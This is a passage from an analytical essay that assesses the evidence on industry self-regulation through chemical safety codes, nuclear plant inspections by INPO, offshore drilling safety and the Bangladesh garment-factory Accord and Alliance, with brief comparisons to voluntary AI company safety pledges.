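Matching, which compares members' plants with non-members' plants that look similar in the records, gave a much smaller effect of 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. Members would then have had about 2.25 accidents without the code instead of 1.59, a cut of about 29%. Matching can't adjust for anything missing from the records, so 0.66 is too low if members' plants were more dangerous than they looked, and too high if members had unusually careful managers. It is still the more believable of the two estimates, because it doesn't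 require members to have been four times as dangerous as everyone else.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the savings in property damage at $180 million to $800 million a year. These figures are the two estimates multiplied by $26 million per accident and by 1,037 plants. But 1,037 counts every plant that belonged to a member at any time in the study. Only about 566 did in an average year, and using that number nearly halves both figures. The $26 million average may also be too high, since a fall that kills a worker counts as an accident but may not destroy any property.

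Later data don't confirm the effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, an appendix to a study of audits, applied a similar model to a smaller group of plants. They estimated more accidents among members for 1995 to 2004, but the estimate was not statistically significant. For 2005 to 2010 they estimated fewer accidents among members, significant at the 10% level. They found no significant effect over the whole period.

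Their results also cast doubt on the instrument. In the 2014 paper, Li and colleagues expected companies with a high share of hazardous air pollutants to be less likely to join, because they were already paying for compulsory controls and would not want further costs. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran expected the opposite. Each team found the relationship it had predicted, although it was weak in most of the later versions. The samples and methods differ, but the two periods overlap by seven years, and an instrument that predicts more joining in one dataset and less in another is weak evidence for a 69% effect.

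Li and colleagues offered two explanations for the lack of an effect. The code may have worked only in its early years, or the rest of the industry may have caught up by copying the members, which would hide the code's benefit.

### The law underneath

None of these studies measures a voluntary code on its own. In 1992 OSHA issued its process safety management standard, partly in response to Bhopal. It requires plants that hold more than set quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong, write operating procedures, train workers, maintain critical equipment and investigate incidents. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency added its risk management rule, which also requires plants to work out how a worst-case release would affect their neighbours and to file a plan with the agency.

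Both rules applied to members and non-members of the association, and the government could penalise any company that broke them. The studies therefore estimate what the code added to the law. A company that joined promised to do several things it would soon have to do anyway. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that governments should treat self-regulation as a complement to regulation.

Some of the improvement that the researchers credit to the code could instead be due to the 1992 standard. Members' plants tended to be bigger, so the standard, which applies only above set quantities, probably covered a larger share of them than of nonmembers' plants. The researchers adjusted for plant size and for past inspections and fines, but they don't list coverage by the standard among their adjustments.

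When AI companies made their promises to the White House in 2023, no comparable safety law applied to them, so even a solid finding that Responsible Care reduced accidents would not show that those promises could work without one. Such a finding would be more relevant now in California and Europe, where companies have binding duties in addition to their promises.

### More pollution, fewer accidents

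The code also required members to reduce their pollution, and the results there are worse. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not significant when they compared companies with their own past, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during those years. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Its progress sped up after the code began, mostly because non-members improved faster. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned outsiders' attention to companies that had not joined.

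In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They dealt with self-selection partly by looking at the other plants a company owned. If pressure over a plant in New Jersey persuades a company to join, its plant in Louisiana also comes under the code, for reasons unrelated to that plant. They estimated that the code raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

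The exact figure is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger on 2,735 plants, found no average effect on pollution per employee in most versions of the analysis, and a 7% to 9% rise in toxic air pollution in several. Neither the working paper nor the later version found that the code reduced pollution at the average plant.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the companies kept their promise on safety but not on pollution because improving safety saves money and cutting pollution often doesn't. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs. Preventing them may mainly require attention from managers, and workers have good reason to cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting pollution often means redesigning a process or buying expensive equipment, and a company gains little from reducing releases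 that no law restricts.

Companies may have needed a code to pursue safety even if it pays. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that senior managers overlook dangers until something forces them to look. A chief executive who has to sign a yearly safety report, and then meet competitors who have done better, will probably ask more questions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite a survey at the drilling company Transocean in the weeks before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, in which 46% of crew members felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Managers at such a company won't hear about many dangers unless they look for them.

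The explanation fits both results, but it was proposed after both were known. A better test would be whether the code reduced accidents most at companies with the highest insurance and liability costs. If the explanation is right, an AI developer is more likely to keep a promise to monitor its agents, which also protects its own systems, than a promise to delay a profitable model.

### Compulsory audits from 2005

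In 2002 the association decided to require outside audits. According to Li and colleagues, the association recognised that regulation had caught up with the code and that companies were starting to distance themselves from it. From 2005 members had to have an outside auditor certify their management systems. They had until the end of 2007 to get the first certificate and then had to renew it every three years.

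Many critics had blamed the code's weaknesses on the lack of outside checks. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) tested whether third-party certification reduced accidents by comparing the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants. Using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010, they found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

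Serious accidents are rare, so that doesn't prove audits are useless. The 2014 version of the study covered more plants (1,460) but included only 150 accidents in 16 years.

| | Accidents 1995–2004 | Per year | Accidents 2005–2010 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 32 | 3.2 | 23 | 3.8 |
| Non-members | 59 | 5.9 | 36 | 6.0 |

The best estimate from these data was that certification added 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 fewer to about 0.6 more. Members averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants over the period, so certification could have halved their accidents without the study detecting it.

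The timing may also have hidden some of the effect, because Li and colleagues counted every member as certified from 2005, although some may not have had an audit until 2007. They did find significantly fewer accidents among members in 2009, when members' plants had none. But members' plants also had none in 2004, before the audits began, and testing six years separately gives about a one in four chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

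Li and colleagues suggest that members were already keeping their safety promises because the requirements are cheap to follow and in every plant's own interest. That may explain both why safety improved and why the audits added nothing, if they really did add nothing. They expected audits to matter more for pollution, where companies are tempted to break their promises, and cited early research by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado that found a fall in emissions after 2005. But the published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants.

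The auditors may also have added little to the checks already in law. The 1992 standard required plants to check their own compliance at least every three years, and OSHA could send inspectors. In the 2014 paper, plants that had received more inspections two to five years earlier had significantly fewer accidents. This is weak evidence that inspections prevent accidents, because an accident can trigger an inspection.

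Another possible reason is that the auditors certified management systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reporting faulty valves, that staff know about it and that someone reviews the reports. These checks don't show whether a particular valve will fail. Auditors under the White House accord could have the same problem.

An audit also matters more if failing it has consequences. The worst penalty the association could impose was expulsion, which it had never used against a member for breaking the code. An expelled company would have lost the association's endorsement but could have kept making chemicals under the same federal rules.

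## Nuclear power: inspection by the industry's own institute

Membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is legally voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. A utility that left would probably lose its insurance, so it would have a harder time than an expelled chemical company.

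The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident had told the utilities to set and police their own standards, and it also wanted strict standards from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The industry got its own institute and a tougher regulator at about the same time.

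### How the institute works

The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes INPO in detail because the commission was considering it as a model for oil drilling. INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write and review its report. Since 2021 INPO has sent smaller teams to plants that perform well.

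NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal standards, while INPO's teams compare it with the industry's best practice. The teams avoid checklists so that managers don't aim merely to tick boxes. They also watch operators handle simulated emergencies.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives privately and tells them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site has a 4 must explain it at the meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. At the time of the Oil Spill Commission's report, about 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% (seven to ten sites) had a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. Under Responsible Care, by contrast, chemical companies assessed their own progress.

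Utilities also pay less to insure sites with top grades. Their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual company that covers plants against damage and lost output. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer how it would get equivalent oversight. No utility had ever left, and the Oil Spill Commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss ending coverage for any that did.

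Hardly anyone else sees the grades. Members must keep INPO's reports confidential and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. But the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), partly written by INPO, says that if INPO learns of a breach of federal rules and the utility doesn't report it, INPO must make sure someone does. Confidentiality makes it easier for managers to admit problems, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a plant deserves its grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit, has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

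### Why utilities obey it

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees (1994) argues that one company's accident threatens every other company. If all 66 sites were equally likely to have an accident that turned the public against nuclear power, a utility with one site would face 65 times as much danger from other companies' plants as from its own. This was already true before 1979, but according to Rees each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", and they acted on their shared interest only after an accident that year.

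Shared danger explains why most utilities wanted an institute, but not why the worst of them would obey it. INPO can't revoke a licence, but it can complain to a plant's managers, then to the chief executive and the board, and finally suspend the utility's membership. Rees also argued that INPO's power depended on the backing of the federal regulator, which could close a plant.

The blogger Jack Devanney thinks that INPO's influence came from shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, he argues, the plants in effect insured each other, so each utility had a financial reason to care about the others' safety, and a plant outside INPO would have found it very hard to get insurance. Even on this account, INPO's influence depends partly on a federal law.

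### Peach Bottom

Events at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, fit Rees's argument better. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep at work, according to the Oil Spill Commission. A year later they identified 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved how staff did their jobs. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low", according to *Peach Bottom Chronology* by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

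The NRC's early warnings didn't work either. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations caused by operators' errors, and a senior official wrote to the chairman about their "generally complacent attitude". By that winter, operators on the night shift were sleeping in the control room. At least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same time.

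On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant. The Oil Spill Commission says INPO's concerns prompted the order, but the NRC gave a different reason at the time. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, wrote that the agency had received information that month about sleeping operators and that its investigators had confirmed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* called this information a tip. Stello was the NRC's top staff official, so his account is probably the better evidence, though INPO's complaints may have made the agency more willing to believe the tip.

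INPO had much more influence once the plant was shut, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan as seriously flawed. INPO also called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). On 29 January 1988 the Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) assured the NRC that it was acting on Pate's recommendations, and five days later its president resigned.

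The NRC allowed a restart in April 1989. The shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That included its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history. The fine was at most 0.5% of the total, so losing the use of the plant was a much larger penalty.

INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for more than two years before the NRC ordered it shut down, but the company had not fixed the problems. About ten months after the order, the same kind of criticism led to the company's president losing his job. The case may also have increased INPO's own influence, since executives elsewhere now had a reason to act on its warnings before the NRC got involved.

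### Fewer emergency shutdowns

The official figures show a clear improvement. The table gives automatic scrams and activations of emergency cooling or backup power per reactor, from the NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*. An automatic scram is an emergency shutdown that the reactor's protection system triggers by itself.

| Fiscal year | Automatic scrams per reactor | Safety system activations per reactor |
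|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 2000 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 2001 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2002 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2003 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2004 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 2005 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2006 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 2007 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 2008 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The scram rate fell by 55% between the first year and the last. Single years vary a lot, though, and the average for the last three years was 37% lower than for the first three. Most of the improvement seems to have come earlier. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) cites the industry's own figure, a drop of almost 90% in automatic shutdowns between 1980 and 1995.

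The NRC also counts significant events, which its staff identify by detailed screening. NRC's *Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) says that the average number of these events had been almost zero for more than 25 years. Because the rate was already so low in the 1990s, it is a poor measure of any later improvement.

Scrams are an imperfect measure of safety. Even a simple one costs roughly $10 million, according to INPO's Jeff Place, so a utility has good reason to prevent them even if it cares only about money. The count also excludes cases where an operator shuts down a reactor by hand before the automatic system acts. In 2002, when the industry's scram rate was the lowest in the table up to then, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant.

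### Who deserves the credit

After 1979, the NRC posted at least two resident inspectors at every site, required plants to report serious events immediately, and expanded emergency planning. Its 2022 fact sheet credits these regulatory changes "and other improvements" with making nuclear power safer, but does not name INPO. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a history paper, also credits the new federal rules.

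New rules don't always lead to changes at plants. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, listed 76 high-priority safety improvements still outstanding across at least 62 plants. The NRC had declared some of those issues resolved as early as 1978.

The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO makes today's safety and reliability possible, and called its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections, so he isn't a neutral witness. INPO's Place gave the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

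No reactor stayed outside INPO, so there is no comparison group to help settle this. Camacho mentions 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns. Without non-members, any such result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

If researchers could see INPO's grades, they could partly test whether bad grades lead plants to improve by checking whether plants that received one improved faster than similar plants that narrowly avoided one. Tracking only the worst plants would be misleading, because a plant often does better after an unusually bad year even without help.

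Reactor start-ups may eventually provide a comparison group, because only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. But the start-ups' reactors are smaller and use different technology, so a difference in incident rates could have many causes.

The figures are consistent with INPO having prevented many incidents, but they can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. If Rees is right, the NRC's planned cut in inspections could also weaken INPO, and an AI industry standards body without a strong regulator would lack much of INPO's power.

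### Offshore drilling before and after 2010

US offshore drilling had neither a strong regulator nor an institute like INPO. Its main standard-setter was the American Petroleum Institute (API), which is also the industry's chief lobbyist, whereas INPO does not lobby for nuclear power. An industry representative told the Oil Spill Commission that API's safety standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet.

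In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute (API) published a voluntary recommended practice for safety management, which covers how a company identifies and controls hazards and manages its contractors. The federal regulator, the Minerals Management Service, tried under several administrations to make such systems compulsory, but API resisted. Britain brought in a compulsory approach almost two decades before the United States did, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

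The absence of a nuclear accident in the United States since 1979 is weak evidence that INPO works, as the record of offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico shows. The Gulf had gone about 30 years without a major spill when a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and releasing more than four million barrels of oil. The government made safety management systems mandatory that September.

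From 2004 to 2009, workers in US waters died at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so it is hard to explain the gap by careless companies choosing to drill in America. The gap may reflect other differences, such as the kinds of wells or the regulators' budgets. Deaths are a better measure than injuries because the United States had the highest reported death rate among its international peers but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

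In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (the Oil Spill Commission) recommended both stronger laws and an industry institute. It called for an independent safety agency within the Department of the Interior, outside audits of safety management every three to five years, and public reporting of incidents and near misses. In high-risk areas, companies would also have to show the regulator in advance how they would control the dangers of each operation.

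The industry's institute would audit companies and compare their safety records, as INPO does, but it would have to be separate from API. After five years, an outside body would evaluate whether the institute had improved safety. If it had, the regulator might require any company that wanted to drill to join.

The commission also saw obstacles to copying INPO. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, whereas drilling companies move between sites and guard their technology from competitors. These companies also worried that cooperating on safety could lead to antitrust claims. Rees's account of the divided nuclear industry before 1979 suggests that fragmentation alone does not necessarily prevent an industry from forming such an institute.

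The commission reported only four months after the new rule, too soon to measure its effect on accidents. Researchers could compare later accidents with the Gulf's earlier record, which contains 79 losses of well control between 1996 and 2009, or 5.6 a year. If the rule halved that rate and companies kept drilling at the same pace, about seven years of later data would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. But the government suspended deepwater drilling after the spill, so a simple count would make the rule look more effective than it was. Better reporting would raise the count and hide some of the rule's effect. To account for both, researchers would need the number of wells drilled and consistent accident records.

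## Garment factories in Bangladesh: a voluntary alliance and a binding contract

After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, Western clothing companies split into two groups. About 220 eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract with trade unions that the unions could enforce through arbitration. Another 29 formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which the companies ran themselves and gave unions no such right. Both groups worked in the same industry and country for the same five years, which allows an unusually close comparison between a voluntary programme and a binding contract.

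### What the audits missed

*Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau, 2023) reports that many large buyers already monitored their Bangladeshi suppliers through their own compliance programmes, but workers continued to die in factory accidents. A sweater factory collapse killed 64 people in 2005, two factory fires killed 50 in 2010, and a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory killed 112 in November 2012. Tazreen was making clothes for Walmart as a subcontractor, although Walmart said it had not authorised the work. Buyers' audits could not cover factories that the buyers didn't know they were using.

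The eight-storey Rana Plaza building held five factories that made clothes for Primark, Benetton, Walmart and others. On 23 April 2013, workers noticed deep cracks in its walls and pillars (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, *Five Years After Rana Plaza*, 2018). An engineer declared the building unsafe and the police ordered everyone out, but factory managers told employees to come back the next day or risk losing their jobs. On the morning of 24 April the power failed, and diesel generators weighing several tons each started up on the upper floors. The vibrations brought down the whole building, whose top four floors were illegal. Barrett and colleagues put the death toll at 1,134, while BIGD's *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023) gives at least 1,132.

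Primark's head of ethical trade told Reuters that the company had never "considered structural integrity of buildings as a risk". Its checks covered the inside of a supplier's premises, but not the floors above or below. In a building with five factories, each could have passed such an audit without anyone looking at the pillars.

The narrow scope of the audits doesn't explain everything the auditors missed. After the collapse, the Accord's inspectors found that 97% of its factories lacked a safe way out in a fire, often because gates were locked or boxes blocked the exits. Anyone walking through could have seen these problems. Presumably some auditors didn't report them, or reported them to companies that did nothing. Suppliers' profit margins were usually in the low single digits, and a brand that insisted on expensive repairs might have had to pay more for its clothes. The state didn't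 make up for the failures of private auditing, because it had too few inspectors and some manufacturers bribed officials to avoid enforcement.

### The Accord and the Alliance

Unions and campaigners had drafted a binding safety agreement before the collapse. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Keep all workers safe*, two brands had signed it by 2012, but it needed four signatures to take effect. Other brands did not sign until more than 1,100 people had died. Several American retailers refused to sign the resulting Accord because it involved unions and exposed them to binding arbitration, and they formed the Alliance instead.

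| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | About 220, mostly European | 29, mostly North American |
| Who governed it | Three union and three company representatives, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | A board without union representatives |
| Factories under supervision, early 2018 | 1,631 | 666 |
| Who inspected | Outside firms at first, then the Accord's own engineers | Outside firms at first, then Alliance staff and engineers |
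| Who paid for inspections | Member companies | Member companies |
| Who paid for repairs | Factory owners, on terms that brands had to make affordable | Factory owners, with up to $100 million in loans and other help on offer |
| What a factory risked by refusing | Orders from every member | Orders from every member |
| What a brand risked by refusing | Arbitration | Expulsion, unpaid dues and a one-year termination fee |

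Accord companies each paid up to $500,000 a year, depending on how much they bought from Bangladesh, according to PBS's *5 years after the world's largest garment factory collapse*. Quartz's *Two garment factory disasters a century apart* describes the Alliance's penalties for its members. These penalties gave the Alliance some financial hold over its members, but only the Accord let someone outside the companies demand that a brand meet its obligations.

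The wording on repairs also made less difference than it suggests. Repairing a factory cost roughly $250,000 on average, and the Accord obliged brands to negotiate prices that made repairs "financially feasible". But *Binding Power* (Anner 2018) describes a survey of 223 suppliers in which the prices European buyers paid fell by 9% between 2011 and 2016, not much less than the 11% fall for exports to the United States. The Accord arranged financial help from buyers at only about 100 factories. *Bangladesh Factory Safety*, a 2017 research brief, concluded that neither body firmly obliged brands to fund repairs.

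Both bodies carried out their threat against factories. By early 2018 the Accord had dropped 96 suppliers, about 5% of the factories it had inspected, and the Alliance had dropped 168, about 20%. The Alliance may have had worse factories or been quicker to drop them. Either way, its members cut off suppliers without a contract with unions that forced them to.

Once brands cut off a factory, they lose their influence over it, and it may carry on with the same hazards for buyers in Russia or Bangladesh. Some factories made repairs and returned. Others disputed the decision, including one whose co-owner said her family had spent more than $100,000 on safety while the Accord kept changing its demands.

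### The unions enforce the contract

In 2016 two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union, brought cases against two Accord brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had failed to make their suppliers finish repairs on time and had failed to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear the claims.

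Both brands then settled, so the tribunal never decided whether either had broken the contract. In December 2017 the first agreed to support repairs at its 200 supplier factories, and in January 2018 the second agreed to pay $2.3 million over delays at its 150 factories. The second settlement was about $15,000 per factory, or 6% of the average cost of repairing one. It was still more than any brand would have paid for breaking a non-binding pledge. Nobody can bring such a case under the White House accord on AI, for example, or the cocoa industry's pledges on child labour.

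The unions called the settlements proof that the contract worked. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but they had also shown that a private agreement could make a multinational company pay without a new law. They brought only two cases in five years under a contract that covered about 220 companies. The threat of arbitration may have made the other companies comply, or cases may have been too slow and expensive to bring often.

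### Repairs in both groups

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards repaired, early 2017 | 75% | 75% |
| Hazards repaired, early 2018 | 85% | 88% |
| Factories behind schedule, early 2017 | 94% | 35% |
| Factories that had completed their original repair plan, early 2018 | 127 (8%) | 330 (50%) |

The two bodies counted their own repairs in different ways. The Alliance's 330 factories had reached "substantial completion", which may be an easier standard than the Accord's. The Accord also kept finding new hazards, and about a third of the 131,953 it had recorded by March 2018 came from follow-up visits. Its engineers had confirmed repairs to 74% of the total. A body with tighter deadlines will also have more factories behind schedule.

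Dropping factories can also raise the average. Suppose 80 factories have repaired 90% of their hazards and 20 have repaired 40%, for an average of 80%. If the programme drops those 20, its average rises to 90% without any new repairs. The Alliance dropped a larger share of its factories than the Accord did, which could easily account for its three-point lead in 2018. The figures don't show that the Alliance did better, and they give no sign that the contract led to more repairs.

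Factories made the cheap repairs fastest. By early 2018, 96% of the Accord factories with lockable gates had removed them, but only 41% of those with inadequate fire alarms had installed and verified suitable ones. Factories were slower to fix structural hazards, the kind that destroyed Rana Plaza, than electrical ones, and 44% of those vulnerable to severe wind had not yet fixed the weakness. But the Accord's inspectors found 50 buildings in such danger of collapse that they needed temporary evacuation. This is probably the most direct evidence that inspections prevented deaths, although nobody knows how many of the 50 would have fallen.

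Factories that sold to members of neither body stayed under the government's National Initiative. The government had closed about a third of the 1,549 factories it inspected, but of the 754 it was still following up in early 2018, only 21 (3%) had finished their repairs. It could legally shut the others or cancel their export licences, but hardly anyone believed it would cancel hundreds of licences in the country's most important industry. It had ten boiler inspectors for more than 30,000 boilers across all industries.

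Both private programmes therefore seem to have achieved far more than the state did. But the third group's factories were also poorer and had no large Western customers to lose, so the comparison doesn't show that law is weaker than a pledge. It does suggest that a statute achieves little if factory owners don't expect the government to enforce it.

### Fewer mass deaths, but no separate counts

Barrett and colleagues counted 17 accidents in 2013 that killed at least five people or injured at least ten. From 2014 to 2017 there were between two and five a year. The Nation attributes these figures to researchers at New York University and the Solidarity Center, an American labour organisation. The figures cover the whole sector, including dyeing and spinning plants, and do not separate factories in the Accord, factories in the Alliance and factories in neither.

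2013 is also a poor baseline, because the programmes began in response to that year's disasters. A longer baseline gives a smaller fall. According to Barrett and colleagues, more than 500 workers died in fires and building collapses between 2005 and 2012. The true number was probably higher, since Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports 414 deaths in fires from 2006 to 2009 alone. With the 2005 collapse, the two fires of 2010 and the Tazreen fire added, the total is 640, or 80 a year over the eight years. After 2013, deaths stayed well under 30 a year, a fall of more than half even against the lower count of 500.

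Devex also says that only about 40 workers had died since Rana Plaza, apparently in the factories that the Accord and the Alliance monitored. If so, the figure of 40 can't be compared directly with the 414 deaths, which were in garment factories throughout the country.

The total number of accidents didn't clearly fall. Barrett and colleagues recorded 21 in 2013 and between 20 and 38 in each of the next four years, nearly all of them fires. But 17 of the 21 accidents in 2013 were serious, compared with 14 of the 118 over the next four years. This is probably partly because more people escaped when fires broke out, which fits the removal of locked gates, and partly because most of the small fires in 2013 went unrecorded.

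The absence of another disaster like Rana Plaza is only weak evidence that Bangladesh's garment factories became safer. The country had two garment disasters with more than 100 deaths between 2005 and 2013. At that rate, there was about a 41% chance of having none from 2014 to 2017 even if safety had not improved.

Some dangers were also outside the programmes' scope. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory under the Accord, and killed 13 people. The Accord had checked whether boilers were walled off from workers, but had not inspected the boilers themselves. About 20 workers died in the sector that year, so this explosion would account for most of the deaths.

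### An experiment with safety committees

Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, tested part of the Alliance's work with a randomised experiment, which avoids self-selection. Since July 2013, Bangladeshi law had required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted the rule, and the government took more than two years to publish the details, then barely enforced the rule.

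The published study, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), covers 84 Alliance suppliers with nearly 92,000 workers. Boudreau chose 41 of them at random for immediate enforcement of the committee law, while the other 43 waited until the study ended. In each chosen factory, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days, approved an action plan and monitored it for six months. A factory that repeatedly failed to show progress moved closer to suspension. The law applied to all 84 factories, so the experiment measured what enforcement by buyers added to a statute that the state neglected.

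Boudreau's team visited each factory at the start, after about five months and after about ten. By the second visit, 56% of the committees in the chosen factories had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% in the others. The chosen factories scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on an index of compliance with the committee law. (A standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from one another.) They also scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of safety conditions and awareness, a small but statistically significant effect. Their workers were more likely to have guards on their machines and to wear protective equipment. The committees didn't speed up building repairs, which needed much more money.

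| Measure | Effect of enforcing the committee law |
|---|---|
| Safety index | 0.16 standard deviations better |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic each day | 15% to 16% lower, significant only at the 10% level |
| Injuries in the factory's official register | 25% higher, not significant |

The results in the last two rows point in opposite directions, which may be a reporting effect. The estimates show a fall in recorded major injuries and a rise in minor ones, which fits that explanation, although neither was statistically significant. Boudreau expected this problem and planned from the start to rely mainly on conditions that her team could observe.

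Enforcement improved compliance more in better-managed factories, which Boudreau identified by how often managers met with workers about production. It raised the compliance index by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half and by 0.08 in the other half. The safety index rose by 0.23 and 0.06 respectively, but that gap could be due to chance. Workers in the worse-managed factories also reported lower job satisfaction at first. Pressure from buyers may therefore have less effect in poorly managed factories, even though they need it more.

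After ten months the effect on compliance remained, while the effect on safety was smaller and no longer significant. Nobody died at any of the factories during the study, so it can't show whether the committees prevent deaths.

The experiment also revealed a weakness in the Alliance's monitoring. At 13 of 36 chosen factories that had taken part by the second visit, the committee had not done a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records showed that it had. A couple of factories had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee. These discrepancies are a reason to be cautious about compliance figures that a programme compiles about itself, including the repair rates above.

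### How much the contract mattered

Anner credits the Accord's success to its legal force, the unions' role, its transparency and the brands' share of responsibility for the cost. However, the Accord had no clear lead over the Alliance in repairs. Between early 2017 and early 2018, as the arbitration cases were coming to an end, the share of repaired hazards rose by ten percentage points under the Accord and by 13 under the Alliance. Even a clear lead would not have shown which of Anner's four factors mattered, because the Accord differed from the Alliance in all of them.

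The features the two bodies shared explain the repairs better. Both began after a catastrophe that embarrassed their members worldwide, both sent engineers into every factory, and both could take away a factory's largest customers. An arbitration clause binds the brand, but a factory owner deciding whether to buy fire doors mainly cares about losing orders. Boudreau's experiment supports this explanation, since a voluntary coalition that could suspend suppliers increased their compliance with a law the government had not enforced.

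The Alliance's record is still weak evidence that a voluntary programme would have done as well on its own. American retailers created it as an alternative to the Accord, and they might have promised much less if their European competitors had promised nothing. Some factories also supplied both groups. Babylon Garments, for example, supplied Accord members H&M, Inditex and Tesco as well as Walmart, an Alliance member, so repairs that Accord members demanded could also improve the Alliance's results.

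A contract probably matters most once public attention has moved on. Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause AI development by publishing a new policy, whereas an Accord brand that lost interest in its third year was still bound by its agreement with the unions. But this protection ends when the contract expires. About 55% of the Accord's members had signed the 2018 renewal by March of that year, though those members bought from 79% of its factories. The Alliance closed in December 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined its successor, Nirapon. A later agreement, the International Accord, took effect in September 2021 with more than 190 brands, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Deaths and injuries in the global garment industry*.

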